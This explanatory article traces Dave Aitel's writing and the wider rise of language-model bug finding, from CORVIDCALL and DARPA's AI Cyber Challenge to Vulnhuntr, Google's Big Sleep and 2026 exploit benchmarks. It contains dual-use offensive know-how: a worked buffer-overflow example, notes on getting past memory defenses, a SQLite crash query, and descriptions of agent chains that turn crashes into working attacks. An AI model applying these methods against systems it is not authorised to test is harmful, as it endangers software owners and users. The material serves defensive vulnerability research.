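# Dave Aitel on Language Models, Vulnerability Discovery and Automated Hacking

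## Who Dave Aitel is and how software flaws are found

Dave Aitel is an American computer security researcher who works in offensive security, the study of how to break into computer systems, either to attack them or to show their owners where they are weak. Since 2023 he has also written about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and how much of a hacker's work they can take over. He gives different answers on whether a model can find a flaw in a program, determine whether the flaw matters, and build the attack. He gave some of these answers from outside the AI industry and others as an employee of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

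A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make the software do something its owner does not allow. An exploit is the code or input that uses a vulnerability to carry out an attack.

### Career and outlets

Aitel joined the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, as a research scientist at 18 and stayed for six years. He then worked as a consultant before founding the security company Immunity in 2002, working from Harlem, as he recalled on his blog CyberSecPolitics (2017). Clients paid Immunity to break into their systems, but for a long time most of its business was reviewing the code of products that banks were thinking of buying, according to Aitel's CyberSecPolitics post *Informing cyber policy from the vulnerability treadmill* (2020). If the reviewers found signs of poor code, or if the vendor had no way of handling the flaws they found,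 the bank didn't buy the product. Aitel left his post as Immunity's chief technology officer at the end of 2020. An undated profile, SC Media's *Dave Aitel*, lists him as a partner at Cordyceps Systems, in charge of a machine-learning team, and does not mention OpenAI.

Most of Aitel's technical writing goes to Dailydave, a mailing list he started in 2003. According to the archive's description of the *Daily Dave Mailing List*, it covers vulnerability research, exploit development and industry gossip, and many posts simply advertise Immunity products. Traffic fell from 1,440 messages in 2005 to 41 in 2024. The readers are people who find bugs for a living, so Aitel explains little and jokes a lot. He tells them what he is building and which talks and tools he rates highly.

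In December 2017, Aitel wrote that the blog CyberSecPolitics existed partly because people in offensive security could not understand why Washington's strategists were so wrong. An early post, *A checklist of scenarios for Wassenaar text judging* (2016), attacks export controls on "intrusion software" under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on trade in weapons and sensitive technology. Posts up to 2020 discuss the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, norms for state hacking, and the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose the vulnerabilities it finds. The posts are indirectly relevant to AI because they record how Aitel thought about flaws before language models were capable enough to consult about them.

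Aitel has also written longer essays for policy readers. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Responsible Cyber Offense*, which calls on the major powers to make their hacking operations more predictable. Lawfare, an online magazine on law and national security, published his 2025 essay with the security expert Dan Geer on what AI can and cannot judge.

Aitel wrote some of these texts before he joined OpenAI and others as an employee. Lawfare's author page *Dave Aitel* gives 2024 as the year he joined, but no month. His 2023 posts, including those on the home-built bug finder CORVIDCALL, were therefore written before he joined, but a post of 2 November 2024 on finding flaws with language models could fall on either side. It is fairly clear that he had joined by 28 March 2025, when Aitel (2025), in *OpenAI Security Research*, recommended an OpenAI article, invited the list to an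 event that "we" were holding, and hoped to demonstrate the software he had been working on. That October, the podcast *OpenAI's Dave Aitel talks Aardvark, economics of bug-hunting with LLMs* (2025) introduced him as a member of OpenAI's technical staff.

OpenAI sells the kind of tool that Aitel writes about, and he helps build it. In *feeling the air*, from January 2026, Aitel discussed Aardvark, OpenAI's bug-finding agent, and then asked engineers to join the team. Two months later, Aitel (2026) announced the company's new security product to the list in *OpenAI Codex Security* and asked subscribers to try it. He has a commercial interest in people believing that language models are good at finding vulnerabilities.

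### How people find a flaw

To see what a model would have to do, take a small example. A server written in the programming language C asks each visitor for a name and hands the answer to this function:

```c
void greet(char *input) {
    char name[64];
    strcpy(name, input);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", name);
}
```

The second line sets aside a buffer, 64 bytes of memory, and the third uses `strcpy` to copy the visitor's answer into it. `strcpy` copies until it reaches a zero byte, which marks the end of a text, and does not check whether the text fits. A visitor who sends ten letters gets a greeting, but 200 letters overwrite whatever lies past the end of the buffer. On most machines that includes the return address, which determines where the program continues after the function finishes, so anyone who controls that address can redirect the program.

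Someone reading the code would probably stop at `strcpy`, a notorious function. They would then have to find out where `input` comes from, whether an earlier function cuts long names short, and whether the programmer assumed that a web form would do so. Aitel (2024) argues in *Hacking the Edges of Knowledge* that finding a vulnerability mainly means working out what the code is for and what its author took for granted. A year earlier, in *DARPA AI Challenge!*, he had stressed that a bug finder also has to test those assumptions by building inputs that trigger the suspected flaw and debugging the program. People are slow at this, and in a program of a million lines a reviewer may never open the file that contains `greet`.

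Static analysis is faster. It searches code for flaws without running it, often by tracing data from where an attacker can enter it (the source) to a dangerous operation (the sink). In the example, the source is the network connection and the sink is `strcpy`. An analyser can connect the two almost at once, and do the same for every other copy in the program. But suppose the server already rejects names longer than 50 characters, three functions earlier. If the analyser fails to relate that check to the copy, it will report a flaw that nobody can trigger, which is called a false positive. A large program can yield hundreds of these. Static analysis also tends to miss flaws that don't fit the pattern of source and sink, such as a login procedure that lets a visitor skip a step. In the 2023 post, Aitel warned against using language models merely to rebuild this kind of tool: "You want intuition.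 You want flashes of insight."

Fuzzing finds bugs without insight, by feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer might start from the name "Anna" and then flip, repeat and lengthen it until some version overruns the buffer far enough to crash the server. Modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and mutate it further. Testers also build the program with sanitizers, extra checks that stop it at the first illegal memory access, so they can catch even a one-byte overrun. Isosceles' *Robots Dream of Root Shells*, an essay on the state of bug finding in 2024, explains why this crude method beat cleverer techniques. Real flaws arise from interactions across functions and libraries, and a big program has too many of those for precise analysis to follow. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reports that OSS-Fuzz, the company's service for fuzzing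 open-source software, had helped maintainers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years.

But a fuzzer reaches only the code that someone has connected to it with a fuzz target, or harness, a short program that passes each generated input to the function under test. If nobody writes one that leads to `greet`, the fuzzer will never find the flaw. If each name must arrive with a field giving its exact length, most random changes also produce a message that the server rejects before calling `strcpy`. SPIKE, a fuzzer that Aitel wrote, handles this by letting the tester describe a message as blocks, then recalculates the length fields when the contents grow. Some flaws never cause a crash, such as one that makes a server treat every visitor as its administrator.

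Google had used language models on the harness problem. By November 2024, fuzz targets that AI had written or improved had led to 26 further vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The models played a modest role, since they let the fuzzer reach new code, which it then searched in the usual way.

### From a suspicion to a patch

Finding the suspicious line in `greet` is discovery, the first stage of a longer process, and the stages call for different skills.

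Someone then has to confirm the flaw by sending 200 bytes to the real server, set up as its users set it up, and seeing what happens. If an earlier check rejects long names, the investigation ends. Bigger programs raise more questions. In CyberSecPolitics' *The proxy problem to VEP* (2017), Aitel used the example of DirtyCow, a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. He asked whether it affects Android phones, how old it is, and what happens in unusual configurations or on machines under heavy load. He estimated that each question would take an experienced team at least a day, so ten such questions about each of a hundred bugs would take at least a thousand team-days. Aitel was objecting to a government procedure, but the same arithmetic applies to anyone whose tool reports hundreds of suspected flaws. People were still doing this work in May 2025, when Aitel (2025), in *Typey typey*,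 advertised contract work for someone who could quickly replicate or disprove reported vulnerabilities.

Turning a crash into an attack takes more work. To exploit `greet`, an attacker must overwrite the return address with one that sends the program somewhere useful, and modern systems have defenses against this. One defense places a secret value between the buffer and the return address and halts the program if an overflow changes it. Another shuffles the layout of memory each time the program starts, so that the attacker cannot know which address to write. Getting past these defenses often takes a second flaw. The exploit must also work outside the lab. CyberSecPolitics' *Exploits as Fundamental Metrics for Cyber Power* (2018) argues that testing distinguishes professional work more than technique does. A mature exploit backs off when the target becomes unstable, leaves the program running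 afterwards, and may cover old versions that few people bother with. Bugs that take complicated steps to exploit can work in the lab and fail in the field, so a team with plenty of bugs picks the easy ones.

A flaw is called a zero-day until the software's maintainers learn of it and patch it. Aitel disliked the glamour attached to the term. In the same 2018 post, he called it a mistake to regard all zero-days as equal, or to take the use of one as proof that a government was behind an attack.

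Someone who finds a flaw and wants it fixed reports it to the maintainers. The flaw may then receive a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities; the OpenSSL flaw is CVE-2024-9143. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used download tool curl, complained in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that a security report takes precedence over almost everything else. A bogus report therefore takes a developer away from other bugs and new features, and improves nothing. At that time Stenberg had not yet seen good examples of AI finding security problems.

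The patch for `greet` copies at most 63 characters and adds the closing zero. Once the patch is public, the flaw becomes an N-day, a publicly known vulnerability that has a patch but can still be used against systems that have not been updated. In the 2017 post Aitel recalled patches that stopped an exploit without fixing the underlying flaw. He also recalled teams that thought an announcement described their own zero-day, then learned from the patch that it was a different bug, perhaps in the same function. By 2020 he thought policymakers overemphasised patching. For a badly built piece of network equipment, he advised ripping it out and firing the purchasing manager.

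Maintainers can't just remove their own software when people find flaws in it. The database PostgreSQL usually has a new release in September, but in 2026 version 19 came two months late. This was mainly because its developers had to deal with a flood of flaws that people had found with AI, as the programmer Simon Willison noted among posts tagged "ai-security-research" (2026). Faster discovery had shifted the backlog from finding flaws to fixing them.

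### What a model and an agent add

Language models can process program code because it is text. Shown the function `greet`, a current model will point to `strcpy` and explain the danger much as a human reviewer would. It may do less well at working out whether a long name can reach `strcpy`, because that depends on another part of the program. In 2024 Isosceles named the small size of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at one time, as a practical obstacle. A larger window helps, but Aitel held that year that it was important to choose the code carefully whatever the window's size, because a model does best with the chain of function calls that leads from the user's input to the result. If a model sees `greet` without the function that calls it, it can't tell whether the name's length has already been checked, and if it wrongly assumes there is no check, it reports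 a false positive.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read files, run tests and act on the results. In the example, an agent could search for every call to `greet`, build the server with a sanitizer, send it 200 bytes and read the crash report, which would cover discovery and confirmation in a single run. In *Cyber Reasoning Systems* (March 2025), Aitel still considered it an open question which tools to give a model and how the model could best use them. He also found the test data poor. Researchers want to know which code change introduced a bug and which one fixed it, but the available collections usually provide only a version in which the bug may have been present.

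In 2026, an agent chose among the older methods when the security firm Trail of Bits and OpenAI set the model GPT-5.5-Cyber to work on zlib, a compression library that many people had already reviewed. As PentesterLab (2026) retells their report, the model concluded that reading the code again was unlikely to turn up much, and switched to running it. It made sanitizer builds, reused the project's own tests as starting inputs and wrote harnesses for around a dozen entry points. One test crashed `inflateBack`. The model found that the crash depended on an unrealistic state that the calling program would have to create, and judged that an attacker was unlikely to reach it. The length check in front of `greet` raised the same kind of question. The work went well beyond spotting a dangerous line, though this is a single case from a report that the model's maker helped to produce.

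Agents now write exploits too. A blog post from April 2026, *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, dates this change to the preceding three or four months. It says the systems of 2025 used a model mainly as a static analyser to look for bugs. The newer agents start from an input that only crashes a program and improve it step by step until they have a complete attack. Defences that work by making an exploit tedious to write lose their value, since an agent can keep trying.

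## Early tests: CORVIDCALL, Vulnhuntr and Google's Big Sleep

In August 2023 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced a contest for software that finds and patches vulnerabilities on its own. Aitel had been experimenting with language models for a while. On 29 August he told the Dailydave list about CORVIDCALL, a system he had built with the contest in mind. It used several models, and he wrote that it could "essentially 100% find-and-patch any bug example" he took from public collections on the code-hosting site GitHub.

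### What CORVIDCALL showed

That score is weak evidence of how well the models would find bugs in real code. Because the examples were public, the models may have been trained on them, and perhaps on the corrected versions too. A model that has memorized a fix can repeat it without working out the flaw. Someone had also done much of the searching already by choosing code that contained a bug, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have detected every example.

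The post gives no false-positive rate, and on real code that rate can decide whether a tool is usable. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them vulnerable, and a tool catches all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag about 510 functions, of which roughly one in 50 will be vulnerable. CORVIDCALL could have had that false-positive rate and still scored 100% on the examples. Aitel does not seem to have published a test of it on whole programs.

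Most of the post is about what models do badly. Aitel had found that even the leading ones became much worse at following instructions once the text filled an eighth of the context window. For a window of 32,000 tokens (word fragments), that would be 4,000 tokens, or a few hundred lines of code. He gave no measurements, but concluded that each task had to fit "into a teacup". Windows have since grown. According to Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, in 2025 larger windows, better reasoning and purpose-built tools let models find real bugs in production software. Aitel and Geer's *AI and Secure Code Generation* (June 2025) still counted limited context among the obstacles.

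Aitel also distrusted leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores. He thought a single number describes a model as poorly as it describes a person. He wanted to know, for instance, whether a model detects a mistake in a database query inside a Python program or passes over it as "just a string". His own quick test asked for five Twitter hashtags separated by commas. Smaller models that scored close to GPT-4 on the leaderboards failed when the input was long or in another language. The test is crude, but a bug finder has to pass the model's answers to other programs, which need a fixed format.

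Aitel suggested designing a bug finder to copy what human auditors do and giving the models data-flow diagrams and summaries of the code. He also said a system should have intuition rather than repeat static analysis, but this advice was much vaguer, and he offered no method beyond a joke about giving machines the equivalent of serotonin.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The contest was a harder test than CORVIDCALL's examples. *SoK* (2026), an academic study of the contest, describes how teams had to build fully autonomous systems that found and patched vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects. The organisers knew which flaws they had planted in the projects, but the systems had to search for them.

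For the semifinal in August 2024, DARPA (2024) ran nearly 40 systems on modified versions of five programs, including the Linux kernel and the database SQLite. Together, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. They also found one real bug in SQLite, which later mattered to Google.

The seven finalists had another year to improve their systems. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the final covered 54 million lines of code and 63 planted flaws. The systems found 54 of these, or 86%, against 37% in the semifinal, and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. (DARPA at first put the number of planted flaws at 70, so some early reports give a lower success rate.)

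The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, six in C code and 12 in Java. They patched 11 of these, and CyberScoop reported that all 11 were in Java.

The 86% counts every flaw that at least one of the seven systems found, so a user who installs only one should expect a lower rate. DARPA scored teams partly on accuracy, but its summary doesn't give the number of wrong reports. Aitel had advised contestants to build for future models rather than those of 2023. The jump between the two rounds fits that advice but doesn't prove it right, because the teams also spent the year improving the rest of their systems. DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source and set aside a further $1.4 million for teams that got the technology into critical infrastructure.

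### How Vulnhuntr follows an input

In October 2024 the company Protect AI released Vulnhuntr, a free tool that dealt with the teacup problem by choosing what the model reads. Two of its developers, Marcello Salvati and Dan McInerney, explained it at the security conference No Hat. Aitel wrote on 2 November that it was his favorite talk from the conference so far.

Take a small web application in Python that lets visitors download a report by name. One file reads the name from the visitor's request and passes it to a function called `load_report`. The function is in a second file and opens whatever has that name in the folder `reports`. If nothing removes the characters `../`, which mean "go up one folder", a visitor can climb out of `reports` and read the server's passwords. Protect AI's *Vulnhuntr* lays out a procedure that would treat this case as follows:

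1. The model summarises the project's README file, so that later prompts can include a description of what the application is for.
2. It reads the first file in full, sees that the file handles input from a remote user, and lists the kinds of vulnerability that might be present.
3. Vulnhuntr sends a second prompt written for one kind, here the unauthorised reading of local files.
4. The model can see the call to `load_report` but not the function itself, so it asks for the code. A Python library called Jedi, which programmers' editors use to complete half-typed names, locates the function in the second file, and Vulnhuntr adds it to the prompt.
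5. The model keeps asking for functions, classes and variables until it has the whole call chain from the visitor's request to the server's response.
6. It then gives its reasoning, a sample exploit and a confidence score. A score of 7 means that someone should investigate, and 8 or more that the flaw is very likely real.

The chain also includes any check between the visitor and the dangerous operation. In Help Net Security's *Vulnhuntr*, McInerney said that irrelevant code made a model more likely to miss real vulnerabilities or report nonexistent ones, and that the step-by-step structure reduced these false reports.

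Vulnhuntr does not run the exploits it writes, and an example from the project's own showcase suggests why that matters. In Ragflow, a program for searching documents with AI, the model reported that a user could run commands on the server, and scored the finding 8. Its sample exploit puts a Python command into a field that Ragflow uses to look up a value by name in a dictionary. Python doesn't execute text just because a program looks it up, so the attack would need a further step that the model didn't identify. Ragflow's developers changed the code anyway, and Vulnhuntr's makers count the flaw among their discoveries.

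They reported more than a dozen zero-days in popular Python projects when they released the tool, according to Dark Reading's *Open Source LLM Tool Sniffs Out Python Zero-Days* (2024). The tool covered seven kinds of vulnerability, all in Python. A new developer has since continued it in a separate version that can stop when it reaches a spending limit. The project sent users to Huntr, a site where they could be paid for what they found. Huntr, now owned by the security company Palo Alto Networks, stopped taking reports on open-source software on 30 June 2026, largely to spare maintainers the work of sorting them.

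### The six lessons

Aitel summarised the talk for the list as six lessons and added remarks of his own. He doesn't always mark where the summary stops, so the division below between the talk's lessons and his remarks is less certain in the last two rows.

| What Salvati and McInerney advised | What Aitel added |
|---|---|
| Give the model narrow tasks and require structured answers, because it is unreliable on broad ones. | The naive metrics that people publish for models are probably not useful. |
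| Supply small, relevant pieces of code, such as the call chain from input to output. | This matters even with a huge context window. |
| Use an existing library to find the code. For C and C++, rewrite the tool around the parser tree-sitter. | For Python he would have used a plug-in for a programmer's editor, which also gives access to a debugger. |
| Write prompts carefully, with clear instructions and tags that mark the parts. | The larger the model, the less this matters. A comparison of models should not introduce prompts as a variable. |
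| Use models to find ways around security checks and flaws that take several steps, which static analysis can miss. | Much work remains on how models do this and where their limits are. |
| Be wary of fine-tuning (further training) on vulnerability data, which causes false positives, and of automatic document retrieval, which may fetch the wrong code. | It is good to know that everyone has these problems, since most people would have built such a tool this way. |

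Aitel's remark on prompts has held up well. A speaker on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever recalled in 2026 that models could find real vulnerabilities well over a year earlier if given the right prompts and surrounding software. By then Willison was quoting a prediction that much of the important research would soon consist of pointing an agent at a program's source and typing "find me zero days".

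The advice about choosing context is different, because developers still put a lot of work into that choice. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says Chrome's security team asks programmers to write files for the models describing which parts of the code trust which others. A second agent, working in a separate context, reads these files and criticises the first agent's findings. The team also gives its models a knowledge base with every earlier Chrome CVE and the full history of the code. This looks like a form of the retrieval that the Vulnhuntr developers had warned about, but they were worried about finding the exact code to analyse, while Chrome's team wants to add background knowledge.

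### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days in widely used software, started on the problem around the same time as Aitel. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* dates the start of the team's first system, Naptime, to mid-2023. Naptime was meant to make a model closely follow a human expert's working process, much as Aitel recommended that August. Naptime became Big Sleep after Google DeepMind joined the work. Aitel does not seem to have commented publicly on Big Sleep.

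The agent did variant analysis rather than an open search. It started from a flaw that someone had already fixed and looked for a similar one nearby. Google Project Zero (2024) considered this a better fit for the models of the day because it gave them a definite theory to test. The team chose SQLite because of a bug a contestant had found there in DARPA's semifinal. It collected recent changes to the code, removed the trivial ones, gave the agent the description and text of the rest, and asked what related problems might remain.

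The flaw was in a feature that presents a generated series of numbers as if it were a database table. SQLite numbers the columns of each table, but uses −1 for the row's built-in identifier, ROWID. A function called `seriesBestIndex` subtracted one from the column number and used the result as a position in a seven-item list. For ROWID the result was −2, so the function wrote to memory before the start of the list. In a normal build this would damage a pointer that the function soon uses, which an attacker could probably exploit.

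The agent, which ran on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, took an indirect route to the flaw. It started from a large change in a related part of SQLite and suspected, rather vaguely, that the program mishandled search conditions. It adapted a test that came with the change, but the test needed a module that was missing from its copy of SQLite. So the agent searched the source for built-in tables it could use instead, picked the number series, and wrote new queries until one crashed the program. Only after the crash did it explain the cause clearly and write a query aimed at it:

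```sql
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

The team compared this to how a human researcher starts with one idea and ends up finding a slightly different bug. The agent's test build also helped by including a check that stopped the program as soon as the position fell outside the permitted range. Google Project Zero reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release.

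Fuzzers had missed the flaw partly because one of the existing harnesses left out the number-series feature and another contained an older version of the function without the flaw. The team then set up a suitable harness and ran the fuzzer AFL for 150 CPU-hours, but it still found nothing. The faulty lines also ran during harmless queries, so reaching them didn't guide the fuzzer toward the flaw.

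Google Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. McInerney has pointed out that Vulnhuntr's zero-days came earlier. Both claims can be true, since Vulnhuntr looks for web vulnerabilities in Python, not memory flaws. Google's team thought a fuzzer built specially for the target would probably have been at least as effective. The team described one successful run but didn't say how many others found nothing.

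Big Sleep has moved from experiment to practical use. In July 2025 Google Cloud said it had helped foil an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild, which Google believed was a first for an AI agent. The next month Google announced 20 flaws that the agent had found and reproduced by itself. A company spokesperson quoted on Slashdot said a human expert checked each report before it went out.

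By July 2026 Big Sleep was part of Chrome's routine testing. Big Sleep and another Google tool, CodeMender, examine all changes to the browser's code every 24 hours, and in May they kept more than 20 vulnerabilities out of the released product. Google also fixed 1,072 security bugs in two successive versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 combined. That total includes bugs found by outside researchers and other tools, so it is a poor measure of Big Sleep's share. For example, a separate agent built on Gemini found a flaw more than 13 years old that could let an attacker read files on the user's computer.

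### Models as assistants to fuzzers

In 2024 Google also had models write harnesses for OSS-Fuzz. It first gave the model the source code for the function to test and the functions that call it. The model drafted a harness, and the system tried to compile it and sent any error messages back for the model to fix.

A harness that compiles may still be wrong, so the next step is to run it briefly. One harness crashed immediately because it called an SQLite function to open a piece of data in a table that didn't exist. The model identified the problem and added a command to create the table. After a longer run, the model also sorts the crashes. When a harness for the compression library Snappy crashed, the model correctly traced the crash to the harness, which had freed memory that Snappy still needed. Without that step, the crash could have reached Snappy's maintainers as a false positive.

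The method extended testing to more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The flaw it found in OpenSSL had probably been there for two decades, where no existing human-written harness could reach it. In the data-format library cJSON, a model-written harness exposed a bug in a function that a human-written one already tested. A fuzzer can run every line of a function and still miss the combination of settings that makes it fail.

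Models can also write inputs for fuzzers. SQLite rejects most random text because it isn't valid SQL. Project Zero found that AFL could reach the number-series flaw quickly only if it started from a query very close to the one that caused the crash. Big Sleep wrote such a query. A model could also write varied, valid queries for the fuzzer to change, which would combine the model's ability to write SQL with the fuzzer's speed.

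In October 2025, when it was still unclear whether fuzzers would remain necessary, the hosts of the podcast Three Buddy Problem pressed Aitel on where models beat them. Chrome's developers have kept investing in both models and fuzzers. Bawa (2026), in *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security*, reported work on making fuzzing of the browser's JavaScript engine more reliable and on running most of Chrome's existing fuzzers on Android. In July 2026, when AI agents were already searching the whole codebase, Google still considered fuzzing especially effective at finding bugs that arise between distant parts of a program or require a combination of seemingly unrelated operations.

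## The 2025 essay with Dan Geer on what AI can and cannot judge

In June 2025, Lawfare published *AI and Secure Code Generation*, an essay by Aitel and Dan Geer. Geer has worked for decades on how to measure security and is a senior fellow at In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Aitel was working for OpenAI by then.

Language models wrote a quarter of Google's new code at the end of 2024. Aitel and Geer ask whether such code has more or fewer bugs than human-written code, or new kinds of bugs, but they leave the question open because they think the field lacks the metrics to answer it. Most of the essay is about models that read code, and several of its claims about them are specific enough to check against the events of 2026.

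### Zero-days as a test for models

Aitel and Geer called finding zero-days in mature, widely used software "the one true unsaturated evaluation left" for language models. An evaluation is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. A model may have memorised CORVIDCALL's public examples, but it can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has published. The software's maintainers, who have no reason to favour the tool, also check the flaws it reports.

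The security company AISLE chose live software as its benchmark for much the same reasons. On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL's developers announced 12 vulnerabilities. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* reports that AISLE's AI system had found all of them, and OpenSSL's chief technology officer confirmed this. The most serious was a buffer overflow in code that reads encrypted messages. An attacker could trigger it without a valid key, because the program copied the data before checking it. Three dated from 1998 to 2000. People at AISLE chose the target and reviewed the reports but left the search to the system. The company doesn't say how many false positives it discarded. One reader replied that none of the 12 flaws reportedly affects BoringSSL, Google's version of the library, so OpenSSL may be an easier target than its reputation suggests.

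Mozilla's numbers for its Firefox browser are much larger. Willison's *50 posts tagged “ai-security-research”* includes a statement by Firefox's technology chief that version 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources that month, compared with 17 to 31 a month in 2025.

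The counts of 271 for Firefox and 12 for OpenSSL don't show that Firefox was the easier target, because they measure different things. Mozilla's figures are counts of bugs. OpenSSL's is a count of CVEs, and OpenSSL's developers fix many reported bugs without assigning one. The two measures can differ widely even within one project. By January, AISLE had five CVEs in curl and had privately reported more than 30 other issues, most of them valid.

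Neither number shows how close a model is to finding every flaw, because nobody knows how many remain. When curl's developers had Mythos Preview examine their code in May 2026, it found one real vulnerability, of low severity. AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, says the company's system then found six more in the corrected version, all of which received CVEs.

### Sparse or dense bugs

How many flaws remain also determines whether they are worth fixing. Removing one of a program's six bugs is a real improvement, but removing one of 6,000 hardly matters. Aitel and Geer put this question at the top of their list of unknowns. They argue that if bugs are dense, finding and fixing them wastes time and money, but add that AI might make the question moot by eliminating whole classes of flaws.

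The argument depends on an assumption about how much the bugs found by developers and attackers overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that a program has 6,000 bugs, an attacker has found ten of them, and the developers then fix 300. If the two sides search independently, each of the attacker's bugs has a 5% chance of being among the 300. On average, the developers will have fixed only half a bug out of the attacker's ten, so their work will have done almost nothing to stop the attacker.

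Now suppose both sides use the same model, which can find only 600 of the 6,000 bugs. The 300 fixes then cover half of the bugs the attacker could have found, so on average five of the ten are fixed. The table adds two variations.

| Assumption | Bugs the attacker can reach | Already fixed | Expected loss from the attacker's ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent searches | 6,000 | 300 | 0.5 |
| Same model on both sides | 600 | 300 | 5 |
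| Same model, more fixes | 600 | 540 | 9 |
| Attacker has a newer model that also reaches the first 600 | 2,000 | 300 | 1.5 |

So fixing bugs in a dense program can be worthwhile if the developers fix the ones attackers are likely to find, but it may not be enough. An attacker with five working bugs left has probably lost very little, since an attack may need only one. Even after 540 fixes, there is only about a 35% chance that none of the ten bugs survives. A better model can also undo much of the gain by letting attackers find bugs they couldn't find before.

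There is some evidence that people using AI find the same bugs. Willy Tarreau, who handles security reports for the Linux kernel, said in a comment quoted by Willison that the list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. He said that most were now correct, and that every day different people reported the same bug, possibly found with different tools, which had never happened before. But duplicates would also become more common if the kernel had few bugs left, or because more people were looking. AISLE's six finds in curl are evidence against this overlap, since Mythos Preview had missed them all.

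How many bugs a model can find also depends on how long it searches. Drew Breunig, another writer Willison quotes, noted that Mythos Preview did better in British government tests the more text it could process. Breunig concluded that defenders must spend more on finding exploits than attackers will spend on using them. Users of an open-source library can share that cost.

### Hazard and risk

Finding a bug doesn't establish whether it is dangerous. Aitel and Geer call a flaw that merely exists in the code a hazard, and one that an attacker can reliably exploit a risk. The buffer overflow in `greet` is a hazard, but it poses no risk if an earlier function rejects long names. Security tools tend not to distinguish the two, and label a function "vulnerable" because it resembles past flaws. The essay calls such a tool a "pointing machine" and compares it to a child who can say "dog" but can't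 tell whether the dog bites. Aitel and Geer think security needs a "knowing machine" that understands how the code behaves where people use it.

Aitel and Geer were pessimistic about how close models were to this. They wrote that confirming that an attacker can reach and exploit a flaw on a particular system was "firmly beyond current AI capabilities", and that many obstacles kept models from surpassing even an average human at reading code for bugs. Yet later in the essay they called language models a promising step towards the knowing machine, because models can imagine how a program will run and what an attacker might try. The two passages are hard to reconcile, though the first may describe the present and the second a hope for the future.

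An experiment from the month before shows why caution was reasonable. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, ran OpenAI's model o3 repeatedly on part of the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. As Willison recounts, the model found a flaw Heelan already knew about in eight runs out of 100. With more code to read, it found a new one in one run out of 100. Heelan put the ratio of real findings to noise at about 1 to 50. Finding the new flaw required reasoning about several connections sharing an object in memory, so the model could do difficult analysis, but someone still had to pick out the one good report.

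Aitel saw progress on discovery within months. In *Offensive AI Con* in October, Aitel (2025) praised a talk by Ruikai Peng and Olivier Laflamme on using language models to analyse compiled programs. They had demonstrated the method by finding a zero-day in the built-in software of a popular consumer device.

By spring 2026, agents were also doing much of the judging. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* describes a chain of four agents. The first reads the source and writes hundreds of doubtful reports. The second tries to find an input that reaches each suspected line and discards the reports where it fails. The third tries to trigger the bug, and the fourth turns any crash into an attack. The second and third agents do work that the essay had reserved for people. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (Ptacek, 2026) describes a simpler procedure used by Nicholas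 Carlini of Anthropic. Carlini asks the model for an exploitable flaw, starting from each source file in turn, then gives every report back to the model and asks it to verify the claim. Ptacek puts the success rate at almost 100%, though this figure comes from an interview with an employee of the model's maker.

Independent researchers measured exploitation separately with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities. Each task gives the model a known flaw and requires a working attack. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 tasks (17%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 120 (13%) and GPT-5.4 in 54. No other combination of model and agent reached 15. These scores are high for something supposedly far out of reach a year earlier, but the models failed at most of the tasks.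 The test doesn't measure whether a model can recognise that a flaw is harmless.

The two leading models were further apart on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview achieved a full takeover on 16 to 18 of them, and GPT-5.5 on one or two. But Britain's AI Security Institute had found the models comparable in its own cyber tests, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead depends heavily on the task. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that Mythos Preview also produced 181 usable attacks from flaws in Firefox. Mozilla, though, found that Firefox's existing layers of defence stopped many of the model's attempts. Anthropic initially restricted the model to about 50 organisations.

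Stenberg called the publicity around Mythos Preview a marketing stunt after the model found only one flaw in curl. That result is weak evidence about the model, because other AI tools had already checked curl's code. His later account is more relevant to hazard and risk. By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, and the reports were better than ever, but every vulnerability in the last few years had been of low or medium severity. The security consultancy TrustedSec accepts that the model is good at finding bugs and helping to write exploits, but argues that most organisations have more to fear from stolen passwords, phishing and known flaws they haven't patched.

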